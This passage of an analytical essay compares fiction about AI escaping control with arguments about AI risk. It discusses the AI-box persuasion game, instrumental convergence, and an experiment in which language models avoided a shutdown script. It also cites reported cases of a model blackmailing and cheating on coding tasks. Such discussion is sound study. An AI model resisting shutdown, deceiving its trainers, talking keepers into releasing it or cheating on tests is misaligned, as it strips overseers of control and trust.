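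Finally, Vinge relies on coincidence to provide the Countermeasure. It is stored in the same archive as the Blight, it escapes on the children's ship, and a friendly Power leaves behind someone who can operate it. Nobody has a device like this for AI. The nearest equivalent might be to switch off a large part of the world's computers, and people would have to agree to do it quickly while hospitals, banks and food suppliers still depended on them. The novel does at least show how much harm a remedy could do once containment has failed.

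### How readers apply Vinge to language models

On the forum LessWrong, *satchlj's shortform* quotes the passage about helpful advice, calls Vinge "remarkably prescient" and asks whether anyone has had a really new insight into the broad problem since. That praise is too generous, at least about confinement. The prisoner in the house is memorable, but Vinge hardly discussed the questions that decide whether the argument works, such as which answers people can check.

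*An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* argues that without limits on computation, a single mind would end up taking over everything, and that the real world has no Zones to prevent this. But Vinge arranged the story so that the limits would be necessary, because he needed a reason why a galaxy full of superintelligences still had room for human characters. This plot device is not evidence of how minds behave, so the case for limiting computing power has to rest on other grounds.

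Readers returning to the series in 2026 have noticed resemblances to language models elsewhere in it, especially in the machines that fall short of superintelligence. In the prequel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a process called Focus uses a controlled infection to turn people into obsessive specialists. They translate, analyse data and write programs, but also make confident mistakes. One objection is that the AIs in these books pursue goals more actively than a language model does. The reply is that developers now build agents out of language models. That is fair, but similar skills are little evidence of whether people could contain such a system.

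The children in the sequel are a more useful comparison. They can hardly program without AI, they expect a machine to find a cure for a disease without years of experiments, and they would accept a danger to the whole galaxy to get their tools back. Some readers in 2026 recognise their own dependence in the children's. If people come to need AI that much, keepers might be under pressure to connect a system or leave it running even when they could see the danger, without the system having to offer them any clever advice.

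## Other stories of machines that escape control

The Blight was hostile long before anyone woke it. Most of the other fictional machines that people cite in arguments about AI start out useful, and their makers lose control of them later. Some carry out an order too literally. Some are too powerful to switch off, and one kills its crew to protect a mission. Others are confined and get people to let them out. These stories support different claims about AI, and each includes something the writer put in only because the plot needed it.

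### Orders carried out too literally

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a boy told to fill a water butt uses one of his master's spells to make a broom fetch the water. The broom does this well, but the boy can't remember the spell to stop it, and he nearly drowns. Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), the version most people know. In "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, a couple wish on a magic talisman for £200. Soon afterwards a machine kills their son at the factory where he works, and the company sends them £200 as consolation.

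Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used both tales to write about computers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputes the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Checkers programs already learned from their games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener worried that such machines would pursue exactly the goal they were given, faster than people could follow. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A computer that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons would be much worse. If the rules for winning left out national survival,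 it might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

Speed matters here for a different reason than in Vinge's argument. Vinge's prisoner uses its extra time to work out how to get past its keepers. The bottle factory has no reason to deceive anybody, but it does the damage before its owner understands what is happening.

Wiener retold the tales at greater length in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) and drew a practical lesson from them. People normally get what they want through feedback, by comparing their progress with what they hoped for and changing course if necessary. Someone who makes a wish can't do this, because they only see the result at the end. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also thought fail-safe devices were useful only against dangers that somebody had already recognised.

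The broom is a better analogy than the paw because its damage follows directly from the order. Nate Soares, who was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made this point in an interview with Nautilus, *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”* (2018). Mickey wants a full cauldron, and flooding the workshop is a very reliable way to fill it. But a wish for £200 doesn't require a death. In Jacobs's story, a holy man enchanted the paw to teach people not to defy fate, so it grants wishes cruelly, and that cruelty makes it a horror story. Literal-mindedness explains why the paw doesn't spare the son, but not why it kills him. The broom's story is also contrived, because the sorcerer comes home just in time, which Wiener called a deus ex machina.

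Real systems sometimes behave like the broom. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes one that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block, and it learned to turn the block on end instead. But Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the larger fears about AI, doubts that we can infer much about more capable systems from such cases. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, it refused and explained that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

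This is a good reply to the claim that a machine would misunderstand the request, but a weaker one to the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Soares's example is natural selection, which rewarded people's ancestors for leaving descendants. People now understand this and use contraception anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes a similar complaint in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript. He says nobody at Google would be foolish enough to ask an AI for as many paperclips as possible, but he worries that developers don't know how to give a very capable AI any particular goal and make it keep that goal. Mickey, by contrast, does give the broom the goal he had in mind.

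### Machines that stop people switching them off

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles. The designers seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can interfere with it. Colossus soon discovers a similar Soviet machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The combined system then takes over the world to carry out its makers' instruction to prevent war.

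People use the film to argue against giving a machine power that nobody can take back. It supports this rather well, because Colossus's designers have already removed its off switch for a sensible military reason, so the machine doesn't have to work out how to stop people turning it off. Real governments might also remove the switch if they feared an attack on their command systems. The film can therefore illustrate a human mistake even to someone who doubts that machines will ever want to survive. But the story also needs its human characters to plot in secret, and they do so through a ruse that a machine clever enough to take over the world would probably have suspected. Colossus watches its creator, Forbin, day and night, yet he persuades it to allow him private evenings with a mistress, who is really a colleague carrying messages.

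*The Terminator* (1984) starts from a similar decision. Skynet, an American defence network, causes a nuclear war and then fights the survivors with robots. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot explains that Skynet began learning very fast after it took over strategic defence, and that its frightened operators tried to shut it down. Skynet then fired its missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian response to kill its enemies in America. The films support much the same warning as *Colossus*, but in them the system also resists. Time travel is a plot device that lets a film about a future war take place mostly in Los Angeles in the 1980s.

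In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, and two of them discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips and kills four of the five crew members, telling the survivor that the mission is too important for him to endanger. National Geographic credits HAL with giving the public the idea that intelligent machines could escape human control, though in 1960 Wiener was already responding to the same prediction by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

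HAL usually serves as an example of a machine that protects its assignment from the people who gave it. The film also allows the reading that HAL is simply faulty, since the trouble begins with a false report. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL breaks down because its orders to give accurate information conflict with its orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. The first reading suggests a need for a way to interrupt the machine, the second for better testing, and the third for more consistent orders. A real engineer would have fitted a quicker switch, but for the audience's sake the film has the last astronaut remove HAL's memory units one by one while it pleads and sings.

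### Prisoners who get people to free them

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the head of a technology company invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to test Ava, a humanoid robot he has built. Ava causes power cuts so that they can talk without the cameras, and convinces Caleb that it likes him and is in danger. He changes the security system so that the doors will open. Ava kills its maker and leaves Caleb locked inside. The AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) gets human help in a more businesslike way. Wintermute, which the law forbids to grow, wants to merge with another AI, and recruits a team of criminals to break the locks that keep them apart. It arranges surgery for a hacker whose damaged nerves had ended his career, but has sacs of poison put in his blood vessels. The sacs will dissolve if he doesn't finish the job in time.

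Both stories support the claim that the people around a machine are part of its containment, and may be the weakest part. *Neuromancer* also illustrates how money could make up for not having a body. Wintermute's final lock opens to a spoken word that its makers designed it not to be able to know, so it has to get the word from somebody else, like the prisoner behind a combination lock. Gibson's burglary plot needs this lock, but a company could more easily keep such a secret in a form that nobody can give away by saying it aloud.

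In *Ex Machina*, Ava has a human body and persuades a man to help her escape. Scalzi observes in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* that film AIs behave like people because their literary ancestors are monsters who were once human, such as Frankenstein's, and not steam engines. The film would be hard to make without an actor's face, but an AI could probably win a person's help without one, since many people become attached to chatbots that only send text.

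Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could escape through a text conversation alone. Years before the film, someone on a mailing list told him that they could always refuse to let an AI out of its box. He played the AI in an online chat, the other person played the gatekeeper, and he offered to pay them $10 if they still hadn't released him after a couple of hours. They let him out. A second person, who had seen the result and still thought even a superintelligence couldn't persuade them, played for $20 and also let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, which Yudkowsky considers part of the lesson, since people can't foresee everything a cleverer mind might try.

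Because of the secrecy, nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in, either. They risked only a few dollars and knew that a person was playing the AI. Yudkowsky later wrote that he played three more games for much higher stakes and lost two. The games are decent evidence that a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor guide to whether they will hold out, but they don't give a useful estimate of how often a well-trained guard would fail. In one of Wiener's folk tales, the human persuades the captive instead. A fisherman frees a jinni from a jar, learns that it has vowed to kill whoever released it, and appeals to its vanity until it climbs back in to show that it can fit.

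### The dispute over The Terminator

Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. In 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias asked Kelsey Piper, a reporter who covers AI risk, whether the danger in the films was real. Piper answered that the real risk looks quite different, and that stories of robots with a "deep loathing" for people had made the subject easier to ridicule. Yudkowsky had made the same objection on Harris's podcast, saying that no serious person thinks computer chips will break the laws of physics and develop a basic desire to do "un-nice things" to humans.

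skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied in 2022 that the films contain no such hatred. Both of the explanations they give for Skynet's attack involve a threat. In the first film, a soldier from the future says that the network came to see everybody as dangerous, including the people it was defending. In the second, it responds to an attempt to turn it off. According to skluug, the basic concern is the same in the films and in reality: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves whose goals differ from theirs. Denying the likeness therefore makes listeners feel foolish for having understood.

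Yglesias agreed with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, and noted that the first two films explain Skynet's attack differently. In the first, Skynet seems to follow an instruction to eliminate threats but apply it far too widely, which is close to Wiener's war game. In the second, the operators really are a threat to Skynet, because it can't achieve anything once they shut it down.

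skluug is right about the films' dialogue, and Piper and Yudkowsky are attacking a Skynet that isn't there. Their objection does fit AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive for more than a century so that it can torture them. It hates humanity for giving it a mind and no freedom to use it. A machine that was merely indifferent to people, or that saw them as obstacles, would have no reason to go to this trouble. AM is therefore a poor analogy for the danger that Yudkowsky has in mind.

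### Instrumental convergence

The second explanation of Skynet is an informal version of an argument common in writing on AI risk. Russell pointed out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's dead, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Bostrom's park-bench machine had the same kind of reason to escape. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Yudkowsky adds deception to the list. A con man deceives people to get money, though he may take no pleasure in their false beliefs, and a machine with an unpopular goal could similarly pretend to be friendly in order to achieve it.

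A modest goal doesn't remove the problem if the machine tries to make success as certain as possible. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has to put two identical strawberries on a plate. It could increase its chances a little by preventing anyone from shutting it down, and a little more by building a fortress around the strawberries.

HAL fits this pattern more closely than Skynet does. The audience knows that HAL has a mission and that disconnecting it would endanger that mission. But Skynet's known purpose is to defend the United States, and it responds to the attempted shutdown by starting a war that destroys the country. Either it has acquired another goal, which the films never mention, or it values survival for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. skluug could fairly reply that instrumental convergence is useful because it predicts the behaviour of agents whose goals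 are unknown. Still, the dialogue shows only that Skynet acts in self-defence, and viewers have to infer that its survival serves a further goal.

Thorstad's criticism is that people who use the argument slide from a weak claim to much stronger ones:

| Claim | Applied to a defence computer |
|---|---|
| Survival would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals | The computer can't intercept missiles while it is off |
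| A wide range of agents will therefore try to survive | It will interfere with operators who try to shut it down |
| They will do so even at the cost of a catastrophe | It will kill everyone who could ever shut it down |

The first claim is hard to deny. The second doesn't follow from it, because an agent can have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is stronger still, and it requires assuming that the machine gives human lives no weight, or so little that other goals easily outweigh them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a catastrophe would itself prevent an agent from achieving many possible goals. Skynet's original purpose is one example.

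Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). If you ask a person for coffee, they don't gather the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. But people show this restraint because they want many other things too, including your goodwill. The disagreement is about whether developers can give an AI enough of these other concerns and know that they have succeeded. Instrumental convergence describes what happens if they fail, but doesn't establish how likely failure is.

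Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom the magazine also interviewed, thinks that only something like a living body, which has to keep working to hold itself together, could really care about surviving. On this view, survival has to be a basic concern rather than a subgoal. He may be right about caring, but a machine could protect itself as a subgoal without caring about survival, just as a chess program protects its queen because that helps it win.

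Formal work supports only part of the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers what an agent with randomly chosen goals would probably do. He finds some truth in the idea that it would seek power, but it is often impossible to tell which option offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. Medical school and law school, for example, give a person different kinds of power. This difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent with complete control could bring about the outcome it liked best, so no alternative could lead to a better one. Skynet and Colossus come close to this position because they control nuclear arsenals, but an ordinary office assistant does not. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers a rational agent with random desires, and finds that it tends to preserve those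 desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance.

In one experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials and carried on with the problems. When told to comply, o3 still avoided shutdown in 2% of trials and Grok 4 in 72%, while GPT-5 never did. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

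Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a catastrophic danger. The test involved a single task and no serious harm, and most of the models resisted little. Still, like Russell's coffee robot, the models interfered with the shutdown while trying to finish their work, even though nobody had told them to survive. Clearer instructions then fixed most of the problem. That is reassuring about systems that do as they are told, but less so about a misaligned system, which might understand the instruction and have a goal that outweighed it.

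### The remaining differences

skluug accepts several other objections to the Terminator comparison, at least in part. Time travel is the silliest part of the films, but it has no bearing on the comparison. A person who asks whether AI could be like Skynet isn't asking whether it will send an assassin into the past.

The films also show something close to a fair fight, in which human soldiers hold out for decades and eventually win. A superintelligence would presumably plan much better than Skynet does, which, as skluug says, would make the real danger worse than the film's. The difference also affects what people should do. A viewer might conclude that humanity can wait and fight the machines once they exist, whereas people who fear a superintelligence think the important work has to happen before anyone builds one.

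Skynet's awakening is a better reason to reject the comparison. Skynet becomes self-aware at a precise moment, less than four weeks after going online, and turns dangerous at once. The arguments about instrumental convergence do not depend on self-awareness, and a system with no inner life could still plan to avoid a shutdown. Soares said in 2018 that there was no danger of a self-driving car or a Go program "waking up", and Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to come from a laboratory deliberately trying to build a general intelligence. The scene encourages people to watch for signs of consciousness when they should be testing what a system can do and how it behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. This objection does not apply to Skynet's very fast learning, because some researchers do expect rapid progress once AI can improve itself.

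The comparison with Skynet is weakest for disasters that happen gradually. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two. In one, people hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize for whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. Conditions seem to improve while people slowly lose the ability to change direction. Unlike the Skynet story, this scenario has no attack and no obvious moment to shut the systems down.

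In the second disaster, AI systems that seek influence become established throughout society, and then many of them fail together during a crisis. A Vox article contrasted this with *The Terminator*, taking "influence" to mean persuasion. In a reply that skluug quotes, Christiano confirmed that this was a mistake and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant. The disaster therefore resembles the films more than the article suggested, although it builds up over years.

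Piper suggested Philip Morris, the cigarette company, as a better comparison than Skynet. The company didn't hate smokers, but it did great harm over decades while pursuing profit. That makes it a good analogy for Christiano's first scenario, but a weaker one for an AI that takes control by force, since governments could sue Philip Morris, tax its products and restrict its advertising.

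## Whether fiction can count as evidence

*Fictional evidence* is an invented event that somebody treats as if it had been observed. Vladimir_Nesov, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the mistake as drawing real conclusions from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". For example, viewers can settle an argument about why Skynet attacks by rewatching the Terminator films, but the plot isn't evidence about AI because the screenwriters could have written a different one.

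### The case against fictional evidence

In 2007, Yudkowsky made the best-known case against treating fiction as evidence. He wrote that more than half the time, people mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots when advanced AI came up. They didn't think these stories were true, so he had to explain why it was still a mistake to start from them. His explanation has five premises, some more specific to fiction than others.

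One problem with using fiction as evidence is that writers choose events because they are interesting. Yudkowsky quoted Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film about humanity suddenly dying out, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off monsters or robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A person who knew about extinction only from films would therefore expect plenty of warning and a good chance of winning.

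A reader could try to correct for that bias, but a story also can't be told in probabilities. An analyst can give the stock market a 60% chance of rising, whereas a novelist has to make it rise or fall. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of a probabilistic story, in which the hero takes a weapon aboard an alien spacecraft, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Rolling dice to choose the plot wouldn't help, just as an analyst who rolled a die and then firmly announced that the market would fall would have thrown away the useful part of the analysis. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a Go program can judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end. A story is like just one of those games, and it isn't chosen at random.

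A story's title can also stand for many assumptions at once. In *The Matrix*, machines fight a war against humanity, win it, keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world, so "Will AI be like *The Matrix*?" is several questions in one. Somebody who says yes has agreed to all of this, while a no doesn't make clear which part they reject.

People then discuss the question that the name brings to mind. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Both questions leave out most of the options. People who start from *The Matrix* tend to ask who would win a war with the machines, and may never ask how a machine's goals depend on the way people build it.

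People remember fiction as if it were an observed case. They would ask Yudkowsky whether building a very clever AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were talking about a real war on another planet. Viewers clearly didn't take *Terminator 2* as a prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war.

Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same thing. Someone had argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much cleverer, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He could only say that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, for reasons that might have nothing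 to do with what Vinge expected to happen.

The premise about framing also applies to historical analogies. The officials who saw Vietnam as another Munich let a familiar case define the problem for them. But Munich happened, so it shows that such an outcome is possible, whereas a film's outcome depends on what its writers wanted. The premise about memory is a psychological claim that Yudkowsky supports with anecdotes, though his own slip is a good example because he already knew about the danger.

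### Ten details and a hundred bits

If a story depends on ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader might therefore find every detail convincing and still be wrong to believe the story as a whole.

Real details are seldom independent. For example, if an AI company gets far ahead of its rivals, they have more reason to steal its models. The right calculation multiplies the probability of each detail given the ones before it, and the result may be well above 11%. But it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely detail, and adding a detail can never raise it. People often feel that added detail makes a scenario more likely. In an experiment the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union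 would break off relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations, and gave a higher figure.

Yudkowsky's other calculation concerns where a hypothesis comes from. A *bit* of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. An observation provides one bit if it is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. A hypothesis so specific that it needs 100 bits to reach even odds starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to one against it.

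| Bits of evidence | Odds for the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 104 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A debate over whether the hypothesis is true would be about the last six bits, which take it from doubtful to nearly certain. But it took 98 bits to make the hypothesis worth debating, so someone who picks it out for discussion is acting as if they already had nearly all the evidence they would need. A doctor who wonders whether a patient has a particular rare disease should have a reason to suspect it, such as an unusual symptom, rather than having seen it in a television drama the night before.

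The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much evidence *The Matrix* would need. A vaguer claim needs much less. skluug's comparison with *The Terminator* uses only two of the film's assumptions, a more powerful AI and a difference in goals, so it avoids most of this objection, although the film gives no reason to believe either assumption.

### What a story can still do

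A story can show that something is conceivable. For example, *Neuromancer* is a good answer to the claim that a program without a body could never affect the physical world, because it gives a coherent account of one that pays people to work for it. This doesn't show that such a program is possible in practice, since fiction also makes faster-than-light travel conceivable. To judge that, the reader has to check each step of the story against what people and machines can really do.

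Stories can also supply hypotheses. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke described geostationary satellites before anyone launched one and that John Brunner predicted computer worms, but added that people remember these successes and forget the failures, such as space pirates who navigated by slide rule. The same commenter had collected stories about people who enhance their own intelligence, and was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained. But according to another reply, people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, since they have never come across an alternative. Reading about a hundred different futures makes any one of them seem less inevitable.

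A writer can credit fiction for an idea without relying on the story as evidence. One commenter was writing a paper on self-replicating machines that might destroy civilisations across the galaxy, an idea familiar from Fred Saberhagen's "berserker" stories. They decided to credit Saberhagen with the concept but not discuss the stories further, because little else in them was relevant.

Trying to write a plausible story can expose a gap in a plan. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, compares itself to the American military's war games about Taiwan. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they tried for some time to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it was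 so hard to make the rival countries behave as the plot required. Their difficulty is useful to anyone who plans to slow down when danger appears, because such a plan should explain what the rivals do in the meantime. It is weak evidence that no such plan could work, since several people could have failed to think of one that would.

### What separates a thought experiment from a plot

Some imaginary cases do prove things. Followers of Aristotle believed that heavier objects fall faster, and Galileo asked what would happen if you tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so something is wrong with the rule.

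Once you accept Galileo's rule that heavier stones fall faster, and tie two stones together with string, you can work out the contradiction for yourself, so Galileo couldn't choose a different ending. In a plot, the author decides what happens next, and a reader could accept everything up to that point and still expect something else. A good test is to change the details and see whether the conclusion changes. The colour of Galileo's stones makes no difference, but any detail that does is a premise that somebody has to defend.

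Vinge's prisoner in the house passes this test reasonably well. Changing the decor of the house doesn't affect the argument, but narrowing the data link does, so the width of the link is a premise people can dispute. By contrast, we can't learn anything about AI from the ending of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because Vinge chose to save the galaxy with the Countermeasure and could have doomed it by leaving the device out.

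A thought experiment can mislead if the reader assumes something without noticing, such as that a confined AI would want to be free, as a human prisoner would. But at least other people can find the assumption and challenge it.

### The Sable story

Yudkowsky has since co-written a story of this kind. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, describes the book's three parts in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* as a general case for the danger, a "specific sci-fi story" and a discussion of what to do.

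The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a less friendly review, outlines the story. A company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable, which wipes out humanity with the help of a laboratory-made disease that causes cancer. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains the changes in a video version, gives some of the plot's many other details: Sable works on a large set of mathematics problems, reasons in raw numbers instead of words, and later causes a pandemic in several waves.

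Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website that the scenario "isn't a prediction" (*Resources for Part II*) and that every detail is an opportunity for the story to be wrong (*Why did you pick this setup?*). They set it in the near future because that was easier to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers wouldn't believe, much as someone in 1925 would have struggled with an account of social media and obesity. Their story is therefore "more plausible, and thus less realistic". On other pages, they acknowledge that Galvanic is fairly careful because this gives Sable a challenge, and that Sable's expansion is especially slow so that readers can follow it. The needs of storytelling shaped the plot, as Yudkowsky's 2007 essay would lead you to expect.

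They answer the ten-details calculation by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. The website lists several other ways the story could have begun. For example, AI progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm, or it might continue gradually, with people patching each problem, until one ordinary day the AIs become able to push humanity aside. If nearly every path leads to the same outcome, that outcome is likely even though each path is unlikely.

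An outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. Nobody can predict the order of wins and losses at a roulette table, but the casino will almost certainly be ahead by the end of the year. We know this from the odds on the wheel. A story about one gambler's terrible night wouldn't establish those odds, and neither would a hundred such stories by the same writer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but those stories would only show what the two of them could imagine. They accept that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book. They also invite unconvinced readers to write a detailed story in which everything goes well, and expect it to depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak, but whether such an AI is unrealistic depends on those same arguments.

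In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier thinks the story relies on a premise the book never defends, a "fast takeoff" in which AI jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it. According to Collier, the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees. If Collier is right, this is a more serious fault than an unlikely detail, because the story makes readers familiar with a premise the book hasn't argued for. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, Collier preferred *AI 2027*, in which humanity fails for "plausible, conditional, human reasons" and could have done otherwise.

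The Sable story is more useful for finding weak defences. Another page on the website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, suggests that governments could require every laboratory that makes DNA to check its orders for anything known to be dangerous. People can find out which laboratories already do this, and any gap would also help a human terrorist, so the case for closing it doesn't depend on Sable.

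### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book's method most harshly, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter is a story or opens with an allegory. The chapter on why AI would be misaligned has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary chatbot called Mink, but, they write, "effectively zero empirical research".

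Mink, a fictional AI, is trained to keep users engaged in conversation. In one version of the story, it becomes superintelligent and keeps people in cages, where they have to chat all day and express delight. In another, it prefers artificial partners and kills everyone. It might also come to prefer angry partners, or meaningless strings of text that it finds more engaging than any conversation.

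As a thought experiment, Mink supports the modest conclusion that success in training doesn't reveal which goal a system has, because all these goals could produce a chatbot that keeps users talking during training. This still follows if you replace the cages with something else. But the vignettes can't show that real training produces strange goals, or how often. Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence about real systems to show that, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for it.

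As evidence, the book's online appendix lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what you would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, and that most chatbots rarely behave this way. That seems a fair reply to the word "alien". However, a commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum repost pointed out that a superintelligence wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since ordinary selfish ones might be enough.

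Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but it would be silly to believe that without specific evidence. The comparison works because we know a lot about coworkers and how rarely they poison people. We know much less about what goes on inside an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendly answers are weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it gave them. If friendly answers are equally likely whether the AI's goals are good or bad, they provide zero bits of evidence. That is a good reason not to be reassured by politeness, but not a reason to be alarmed by it, so the dispute returns to how likely bad goals were in the first place.

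Other forum replies defend reasoning that doesn't begin with data. Some dangers might not appear until a system is very capable, so demanding examples now could mean waiting too long. One commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, we should worry that a superhuman model could find one too. This is the conceivability argument again, and it justifies concern better than it justifies the near-certainty in the book's title. Another commenter, who found the book's general conclusion fairly convincing but not its presentation, wanted critics to answer the best version of the case. Barnett and colleagues chose the book because it came closest to a standard statement of that case. That seems reasonable, but refuting the book doesn't refute everyone who worries about AI.

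Some defenders add that the demand for falsifiable predictions applies to optimists as well as pessimists. Someone who expected capable AI agents decades ago made a prediction that could have failed, and did better than people who thought such agents were impossible. But if two people both expected agents and disagree only about whether the agents will eventually kill everyone, today's observations may not show who is right, and the optimist's theory is then as hard to test as the pessimist's. A critic can still reply that someone who is very confident about that outcome should be able to predict something surprising that will happen before it.

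Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once they are fully grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would make them safer. But their own example, a population of humans engineered over many generations to be far more intelligent than the rest of us, is also imaginary. Both analogies depend on whether people would notice problems while they could still correct them. Barnett and colleagues do have real evidence on this point, since language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed problems. That evidence supports their side for faults that show up in use, but it is less useful for a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave.

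### A scenario with numbers

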